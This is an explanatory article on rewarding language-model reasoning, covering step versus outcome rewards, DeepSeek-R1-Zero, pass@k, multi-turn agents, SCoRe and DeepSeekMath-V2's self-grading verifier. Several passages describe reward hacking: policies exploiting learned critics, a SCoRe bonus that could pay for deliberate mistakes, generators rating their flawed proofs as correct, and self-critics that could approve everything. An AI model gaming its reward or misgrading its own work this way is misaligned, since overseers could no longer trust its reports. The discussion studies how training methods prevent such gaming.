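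Learned step critics did worse than outcome-only training in the same experiment. Outcome-only training reached 81.5% accuracy. With the final-rating reward still in place, accuracy was 78.2% when a general language model judged the steps and 76.8% when a medical process reward model did. Pronesti and colleagues report these figures but describe the critics as an improvement on outcome-only training.

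The rules that check each step are deterministic, but the reference answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, so the rewards still depend on a language model's judgement. Without the reward for the final rating, accuracy was only 40.2%, compared with 32.9% for the untrained model. Correct answers to the questions should lead to the correct rating through the decision tree, so either the model often failed to follow its own answers, or the reference answers often led to different ratings from the human reviewers'.

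Other work extends the approach to tasks with different structures. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first teaches the model a fixed format so that software can extract individual claims from the reasoning and compare them with known facts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation in a program against its declared input and output types, so it needs no step labels. For agents that work through long tasks, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks intermediate results, ignoring the surrounding reasoning, and rewards sound ones even if the agent never submits a valid final answer. All of these methods require someone to specify in advance what a good intermediate step looks like, which is easier for a database query than for an original proof.

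### How large the gains are

The table compares results, in percent, from training on outcome rewards alone and from training that adds step or token rewards. The first-fatal-mistake row shows results for Zhang and colleagues' method combined with an answer key.

| Method | Model trained | Test | Outcome only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | seven benchmarks, 240 steps | 36.9 | 41.0 |
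| First-fatal-mistake rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| PRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | eight benchmarks | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| VPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | eight benchmarks | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Rule-checked steps | Qwen2.5-7B | risk of bias, accuracy | 81.5 | 87.9 |

The gains range from 1.4 to 6.4 points, and the largest comes from the task with rule-checked steps. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and come from one family. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with step scores, but it did no better than when they used scores from the outcome-trained critic (12.9% wrong answers against 12.7%).

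Much of the help in these experiments also came from models other than the one being trained. PRPO and VPPO used an existing critic with 7 billion parameters, larger than several of the policies that learned from it, and the medical step labels came from a model more than fifty times the size of the policy. A developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to provide this help. PRIME comes closest to that situation, since its critic starts as a copy of the policy and learns only from the graded outcomes of the policy's own attempts.

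## Reward on the final answer alone: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, using a program that checked the final answer and the layout of the response. No critic scored the reasoning steps. During training the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its own work, though nothing rewarded rechecking directly. DeepSeek presented this as self-reflection emerging from outcome reward. Later experiments suggest that base models already recheck their work occasionally, and that the training mostly changes how often and where they do it.

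### The R1-Zero experiment

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, partly because people tend to omit their checking from written solutions. The prompt told the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

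The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. Accuracy meant matching the reference answer in mathematics and passing a set of tests in coding. The reasoning problems also included multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

Over 10,400 training steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of the run at $202,000 in rented computing time, which doesn't include pretraining the base model.

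During training, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started the derivation again.

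GRPO can produce this change without any reward for checking. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and rechecks its work in eight of them. Four of those eight succeed, but only two of the other eight do. With six successes in 16, each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The rechecking attempts average +0.26 and the others −0.26. Every token gets its attempt's advantage, so training makes "wait" more likely, along with whatever else the rechecking attempts had in common. The base model has to recheck at least occasionally for this to work, because GRPO can only reinforce what appears in its samples.

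The word counts are weaker evidence of a sudden insight than the phrase "aha moment" implies. Longer responses contain more of most words, so some of the increase may come from length alone. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same point, so the higher limit may explain some of them. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review. The version in Nature, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, still calls the episode an "aha moment".

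### Why DeepSeek gave up on step critics and tree search

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label reliably at scale. The policy also learns to exploit the critic, and repeatedly retraining the critic takes a lot of resources. DeepSeek still considers step critics useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

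Its other failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The model wrote its answer in parts, a value model estimated which partial answers were promising, and the search extended those. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found. A language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than a chess player can move on a given turn, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could expand each partial answer. This sometimes left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough for each round of search and training to improve on the last.

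These accounts are qualitative, and DeepSeek says they don't rule out either approach. Later step-critic methods such as PRIME and VPPO beat outcome-only training, though on much smaller models.

### R1 itself had rewards on its reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. These came from R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. R1 therefore writes "I" partly because DeepSeek chose that style. The paper warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. After this fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, with more fine-tuning in between.

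R1's training also rewarded the chain of thought directly. One reward was the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek applied the safety reward model to the whole response, including the reasoning, but applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. It used these learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use risked reward hacking. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero, but followed instructions much better.

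### Where the rechecking came from

R1-Zero may not have developed its reflective behavior from scratch. According to DeepSeek's paper, the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with much mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a lot of worked reasoning.

As a control, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The gain therefore probably doesn't depend on copying traces from OpenAI's reasoning models. The model could still have learned to reflect from people, who also write "wait, that's wrong" on the web. The evidence is also a rise in accuracy rather than a count of reflective behaviour.

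The starting model matters. DeepSeek's early runs with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the smaller of the two. Its specialised mathematical training may have given it more skills for outcome reward to reinforce.

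Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether reflective words account for the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on final answers, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model already wrote "Wait" 0.3 times per response, and training increased this to 5.7. Responses also doubled in length, so the word became roughly nine times as common per token.

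Simply inserting the word "Wait" into the base model's text did not help. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced it at points where the base and trained models often disagreed, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they instead inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word almost as often.

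In a different intervention, the base model sampled each token as usual unless its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, in which case the software used the trained model's most likely token. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing just the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it.

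Most of the borrowed tokens were not reflective. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were opening, pause or "re-" words. One possible explanation is that training makes the model better at detecting errors in its reasoning. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because it never borrowed only the trained model's reflective tokens. A borrowed token can also change everything that follows, so borrowing 4% of the tokens may affect much more than 4% of the solution.

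### Pass@k and whether training adds abilities

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing habits more reliable, it may not let a model solve anything it couldn't solve before. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

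Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 26%. Training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to zero, so pass@1 rises to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew. They concluded that current training with checkable rewards mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach.

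*ProRL*, published the same year by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, was the most direct reply. They argued that earlier runs were too short and too narrow, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy to keep the run stable. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. The improvement was largest where the base model had been weakest, which suggests that both results could be right for different tasks.

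*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues found to the usual training recipe rather than to reinforcement learning itself. GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem when every attempt fails, and those are the problems that need new reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum that controls which problems the model sees as training proceeds.

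Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems solved at least once. The last column shows results for the hybrid that uses the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
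| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the hybrid beats the trained model at that point, so the trained model's choices are more useful than its own coverage suggests. This may be partly because the trained model's responses are less diverse. It began its 16 responses to a problem in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 9.7 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model. The hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts is less certain, since the 95% interval just includes zero.

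Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is also of little use unless something can identify it. Greater reliability helps a user who gets only one answer, even if the model has learned nothing new.

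DeepSeek's results on smaller models show that a model can also gain ability by learning from a stronger model's solutions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A model of the same size fine-tuned on data generated with R1 scored 72.6%, and its training took less compute.

### Error recovery over many turns

The pattern changes for agents, which take an action, see the result and then act again. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after GRPO training on four kinds of interactive task, including coding and database queries. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

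The improvement didn't come from better individual actions. Zhu and colleagues put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and scored their next actions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they calculated the exact value of each move. In a multi-turn coding task, they used the share of unit tests passed. The trained model's action scored higher in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the coding ones.

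The result reversed when the experimenters inserted a mistake. The trained model then chose better in 65.7% of the FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of the coding cases. Continuing from the same mistakes, it succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake and 38.5% in coding, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the base model. This is better evidence that outcome reward can improve self-correction than a count of the word "wait", because the experimenters inserted the errors themselves and measured how often the models recovered. However, the environment shows an agent the results of its actions, while a model reasoning alone about algebra has to notice its errors without that help.

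Zhu and colleagues suggest that training extends what agents can do because the tasks are long. The base model assigned fairly ordinary probabilities to the trained model's individual actions, but it was very unlikely to produce a whole successful sequence of them. In practice, making such an improbable sequence reliable is hard to distinguish from adding an ability.

The trained model's advantage shrank when it had few turns, and on some tasks the advantage disappeared or reversed. During training on the coding task, the success measure rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. Outcome reward probably allows this because it doesn't penalize an early mistake if the agent later recovers. That is a problem when a mistake can't be undone, as in a financial transaction.

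Step rewards helped when they were accurate. In FrozenLake, rewarding moves by their exact value made performance much steadier under tight turn limits. On a function-calling benchmark with no exact step values, two methods that assign finer-grained credit did about as well as GRPO. Varying the number of turns allowed during training was simpler and improved results across turn limits without any step scores.

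### Rewarding thoughts when there is no answer to check

Outcome reward needs a result that something can check, but most text doesn't come with one. An alternative is to reward a thought for helping the model predict what comes next in a document. *Quiet-STaR*, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2024), did this on ordinary web text. At each position the model wrote several short hidden thoughts and then predicted the next few words of the document. The reward for thought $i$ was

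$$r_i = \log p(\text{next words} \mid \text{text}, \text{thought}_i) - \text{average over the thoughts}.$$

Suppose a textbook continues "so 72 has 12 divisors". The model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 after a thought about adding one to each exponent, and 0.1 after a vague thought. The log probabilities are −0.51 and −2.30, with an average of −1.41, so the first thought gets a reward of +0.90 and the second −0.90. The document serves as the answer key. Without any training on GSM8K, the model's accuracy on that test rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to think at every position, even though many words are easy to predict without thinking. It also rewards thoughts that predict what the author wrote, even if the author was wrong.

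In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a stronger model's judgement as the standard instead of the original text's exact words. They split pretraining documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. For each opening, the judge compared the original continuation, a rewritten version and several attempts by the model in training. The update then favoured the best candidate. Early in training this was usually the original or the rewrite, but the model's own attempts won more often as it improved.

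When applied to an already pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model, the method won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons against ordinary continued pretraining. In relative terms, factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5%. These rewards applied to the continuation, not to any reasoning before it. In a separate stage, Tan and colleagues added reasoning passages to the training text and used a judge's rewards to make them more useful. Both stages rely on a well-trained model, so they transfer its judgement to a new model more than they create judgement from raw text.

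### What open-weight models use in 2026

DeepSeek still relied on outcome rewards when it built its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding with GRPO, which uses no value function. Rules and test cases provided the rewards where results were easy to check. DeepSeek also put explicit pressure on the length of the specialists' reasoning, which it had not done with R1-Zero. It used different length penalties and context limits to produce separate versions for quick and extended thinking.

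The final model did get a signal for every token, but it came from more than ten specialist teachers instead of a step critic. The model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teachers'. One version of this method uses fewer computing resources by looking only at the chosen token. It treats the log ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for that token as an advantage, much like PRIME's token rewards. DeepSeek found that version noisy and often unstable, so it compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

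Moonshot AI temporarily used extra rewards to train Kimi K2.5's coordinating model, which divides a task among several sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a reward for the task result, plus smaller ones for saving time through parallel work and for getting every sub-agent to finish. The two smaller rewards encouraged the coordinator to try parallel work early in training, then shrank to zero, so by the end it couldn't get extra reward for starting needless sub-agents. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

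For tasks that rules can't check, DeepSeek replaced R1's numerical reward models with a judge that uses a written rubric to reason about each attempt. The judge is the policy itself, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to solve tasks at the same time. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and needs few human labels. But a model that misunderstands a problem may approve its own wrong answer, unless something outside the model rewards it for judging accurately.

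## Training a model to check its own work: DeepSeekMath-V2

The simplest way to get a language model to check its work is to ask it to. Self-Refine (2023) has a model answer a question, criticise its answer and revise it. Reflexion, from the same year, also saves the model's written reflections for its next attempt. Neither method changes the model's weights. Both papers reported large gains, and Reflexion passed 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). In later tests, models prompted this way often made their answers worse. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model DeepSeek released in November 2025, was instead trained to check its work, with a reward for grading its own proofs accurately.

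### Why prompting often fails

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

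The earlier gains came partly from how researchers ran the tests. Reflexion's experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With this rule, Huang and colleagues also saw GPT-3.5 improve, to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But under this rule the model never revises a right answer, and a request to revise means that its answer was wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked a new option at random each time would reach 87.9% after two rounds without any self-criticism.

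Another problem was that Self-Refine's feedback prompt for one writing task explained the requirements better than its original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Methods that use several responses also need to be compared with baselines that use the same number. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

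Tayal and colleagues attribute such failures to circularity. A critic with the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer will miss the same errors, and rereading the answer won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

However, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models also miss errors they are able to correct. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. If a model corrects 80% of the mistakes in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own response, its "blind spot" is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut it by 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway, which may explain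 why the models rarely did so.

This finding doesn't rule out shared blind spots. Most of the mistakes were planted, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Accuracy fell in the earlier experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, where the software inserted "Wait" whether or not there was a mistake.

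### SCoRe and the failure of fine-tuning on corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve MATH problems and then look for mistakes, with no hint about whether there were any. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

They first tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful corrections. Accuracy still fell, from 55.4% to 41.2%, probably because no example showed the model leaving a right answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts were right stopped the decline, but the second attempt was only 0.4 points better than the first. Another version, which paired wrong answers with separately generated right ones, gained 1.8 points. When right-to-right examples were added to this version, it gained nothing, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from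 wrong to right.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The first is distribution shift, because the training examples contain the old model's mistakes but the trained model makes different ones. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts and worse at correcting its own. The second, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

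On-policy training solves the first problem because the model trains on its current mistakes. It doesn't solve the second, because repeating a right answer on the training problems gets the same reward as correcting a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a model that rarely changed its answers.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can't raise its score by answering better at first, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the rewards for the two attempts, the total is

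$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. Maximizing the total over both attempts would therefore reward a model for making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. The potential-based shaping described earlier avoids this because its intermediate terms cancel, but SCoRe subtracts the first attempt's score without first adding a matching bonus for it. In practice the model didn't learn to make mistakes on purpose, perhaps because SCoRe attaches the bonus to the second attempt. Its first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, and its second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%.

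The change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4, a 15.6-point improvement. Most of this came from the model spoiling fewer right answers, which it did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. It fixed wrong answers on 5.8% of problems, up from 4.6%. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, better than the 61.8% that training on single attempts gave on the first try. The gain between attempts was larger in coding, where accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

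### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

SCoRe needs an answer key during training, which proofs don't have. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began by training a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and grades the proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

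DeepSeekMath-V2 collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its grade and $s$ is the mathematician's. If the right grade is 0, a verifier that gives 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 earns 0.

This reward checks the verifier's grade but not the reasons for it, so the verifier could be rewarded for correctly failing a proof while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited faults are real and justify the grade. They trained it, like the verifier, on mathematicians' ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with invented reasons could receive zero.

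The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward, so these scores are weaker evidence than mathematicians' ratings would be.

### Why admitting an error pays

The proof-writing model, or generator, could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out faults. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for both tasks. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

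$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its written self-assessment. The table shows the reward when $m = 1$.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
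| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if its self-evaluation reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof correct. Repairing the proof would raise the reward to 1.00, so the best strategy is to find and fix the faults before answering. Deliberately writing a hopeless proof and reporting its flaws gets less than a real attempt, because a proof with a 20% chance of being right, and otherwise fatally flawed, gets 0.34 on average even if the generator always rates it 0.

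The extra 0.24 has a large effect on problems the model can't yet solve. Suppose four responses all contain fatally flawed proofs, and only one correctly labels its proof as flawed. Their rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. Standard GRPO gives that response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, as if it had been the only one to solve the problem. If the reward depended only on the proof, the model would learn nothing from this group.

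The self-grades are less informative than probabilities. If a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, grading it 1 gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that it is perfect exceeds 50%. A generator that maximizes this reward would give the same grade to a proof with a 60% chance of being perfect as to one with a 99% chance.

The incentive to be honest also depends on the verifier detecting the flaw. If the verifier mistakenly scores a flawed proof 1, the generator receives a reward of 1.00 for calling the proof complete and 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0. The verifier therefore has to improve as the generator's errors become subtler.

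### Grading without mathematicians

Harder proofs take experts longer to grade, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported fault is real. A proof gets the lowest grade given by any analysis if the vote upholds enough of the analyses that gave that grade. If the vote upholds no reported faults, the proof gets a grade of 1. Unclear cases are dropped from the dataset or sent to a human. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

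Repeated checking works well if each check has some chance of finding the error. A verifier that detects a particular gap 10% of the time would miss it in all of 64 independent checks only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can never detect the gap, 64 checks are no better than one.

The final model both writes and grades proofs. For difficult contest problems, it started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a new proof for every pair, making 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

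Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. As of November 2025, the results were as follows.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these results with a model trained without the self-grading reward, so the scores show that the whole system works but not how much that reward contributed.

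### A critique after every step

While DeepSeekMath-V2 assesses a finished proof, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique after each reasoning step and mark the step right or wrong. The model first learned the format from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right answer and for correctly judging its own answer in the last critique. The critique reward applied only to the critique tokens, so correctly identifying bad reasoning did not reinforce that reasoning.

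The trained model solved 48.4% of problems on a single attempt across five mathematics benchmarks, up from 41.2% for the base model. It scored 48.5% with critiques switched off, so the critiques don't seem to help while the model is solving a problem. Some or all of the 7.2-point gain may come from the reward for right answers, especially since the first 450 steps of reinforcement learning had no critique reward.

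The critique reward improved the model's judgement. After fine-tuning alone, the model accepted 98.8% of right answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the critique reward raised the share of wrong answers caught to 21.2%. Adding that reward raised it to 42.6%, but acceptance of right answers fell to 89.8%. About 29% of the answers in this test were wrong. At these rates, roughly 21% of the answers the model approves would still be wrong, so its approval is only modest evidence that an answer is right.

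The model's F1 score on individual steps, which here combines accuracy on right and wrong steps, was 67.4%. The best of seven separate process reward models scored 65.9%, even with its threshold tuned on the test labels. GPT-5-mini produced these labels. On one benchmark, it marked 19.2% of steps as wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1%. Using Claude's labels instead barely changed the model's F1 score on that benchmark.

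Xu and colleagues also tried using the model's step marks as rewards for its reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5, and they concluded that the gain wasn't robust. A model trained this way could raise its own reward by approving more steps. The main method avoids this because it rewards the critique only for agreeing with an answer key.

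### A critic that improves with the model

A fixed critic may become less useful as the policy improves. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with newer copies of the policy during training. Their model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, answers questions about recordings. It makes eight attempts at each question, and the critic compares the reasoning in each attempt with the reasoning in the other seven. An attempt scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average score is added to its reward for a right answer and valid format.

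Every 200 steps, the current policy becomes the new critic if it is at least as accurate as the old one on a batch of training questions. Updating the critic at every step would keep changing the standard, while updating it too rarely would let it fall behind the policy.

The comparisons take a lot of compute. Comparing each of eight attempts with the other seven requires 56 critic passes per question, on top of generating the attempts. With 16 attempts, it would require 240. Fan and colleagues didn't measure how much longer the comparisons made training.

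| Training signal | Accuracy on MMAU test-mini |
|---|---|
| Right answer and format only | 74.6% |
| With a frozen external judge | 75.1% |
| With its own critic, updated every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| With its own critic, updated every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| With its own critic, updated every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| With its own critic, updated every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The pattern fits the idea that the critic should improve at a moderate pace, but the differences are small. The test has 1,000 questions, so updating the critic every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 produced only ten more correct answers. Fan and colleagues trained each version only once and chose the interval using this same test. Their evidence that the critic judges reasoning well is also limited, since the human audit covered four cases.

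The critic has a lot of influence over the reward. A wrong attempt that wins all seven comparisons gets 1 from the critic and 0 for its answer, the same total as a right attempt that loses all seven. The critic can therefore cancel the advantage of a correct answer but can't reverse it. The critic also has access to the recording, so it can reject a claim about a doorbell that never rang, which a critic with only the text couldn't check.

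### Is judging easier than producing?

These methods rely on a model being better at judging work than producing it, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. Huang and colleagues raise an objection by asking why a model that can recognise the right answer didn't give it in the first place.

One reason is that a finished attempt gives the model something to test. A model that claims 72 has six divisors can disprove that by listing seven (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9), without knowing the formula. Confirming that the answer is 12 takes more work, because the model has to show that its list is complete. Similarly, one real gap is enough to reject a proof, but approving it requires checking every step. Judging whether a reported fault is real should be easier still, and Shao and colleagues found that models learned this task from fewer examples.

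However, Shao and colleagues say the gap was missing for written proofs at first, because models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The gap also tends to close as the generator improves and its remaining errors become harder to see. They kept the gap from closing by using more computation for checking, which probably works only as long as the verifier can find the errors at least occasionally.

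### What keeps a self-critic accurate

A model that set its own reward with no outside check could earn the maximum reward by approving everything. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts avoids this failure, but it rewards any mistake that most attempts share. Each method above has some outside source of truth. SCoRe, Stepwise Think-Critique and AudioRSI use answer keys during training, and AudioRSI's critic can also consult the recording. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses mathematicians' grades, though in its last two training rounds those grades influenced training mainly through automatic graders that had already been trained on them. If those graders consistently missed a type of error, their labels could pass that flaw on to the next verifier.

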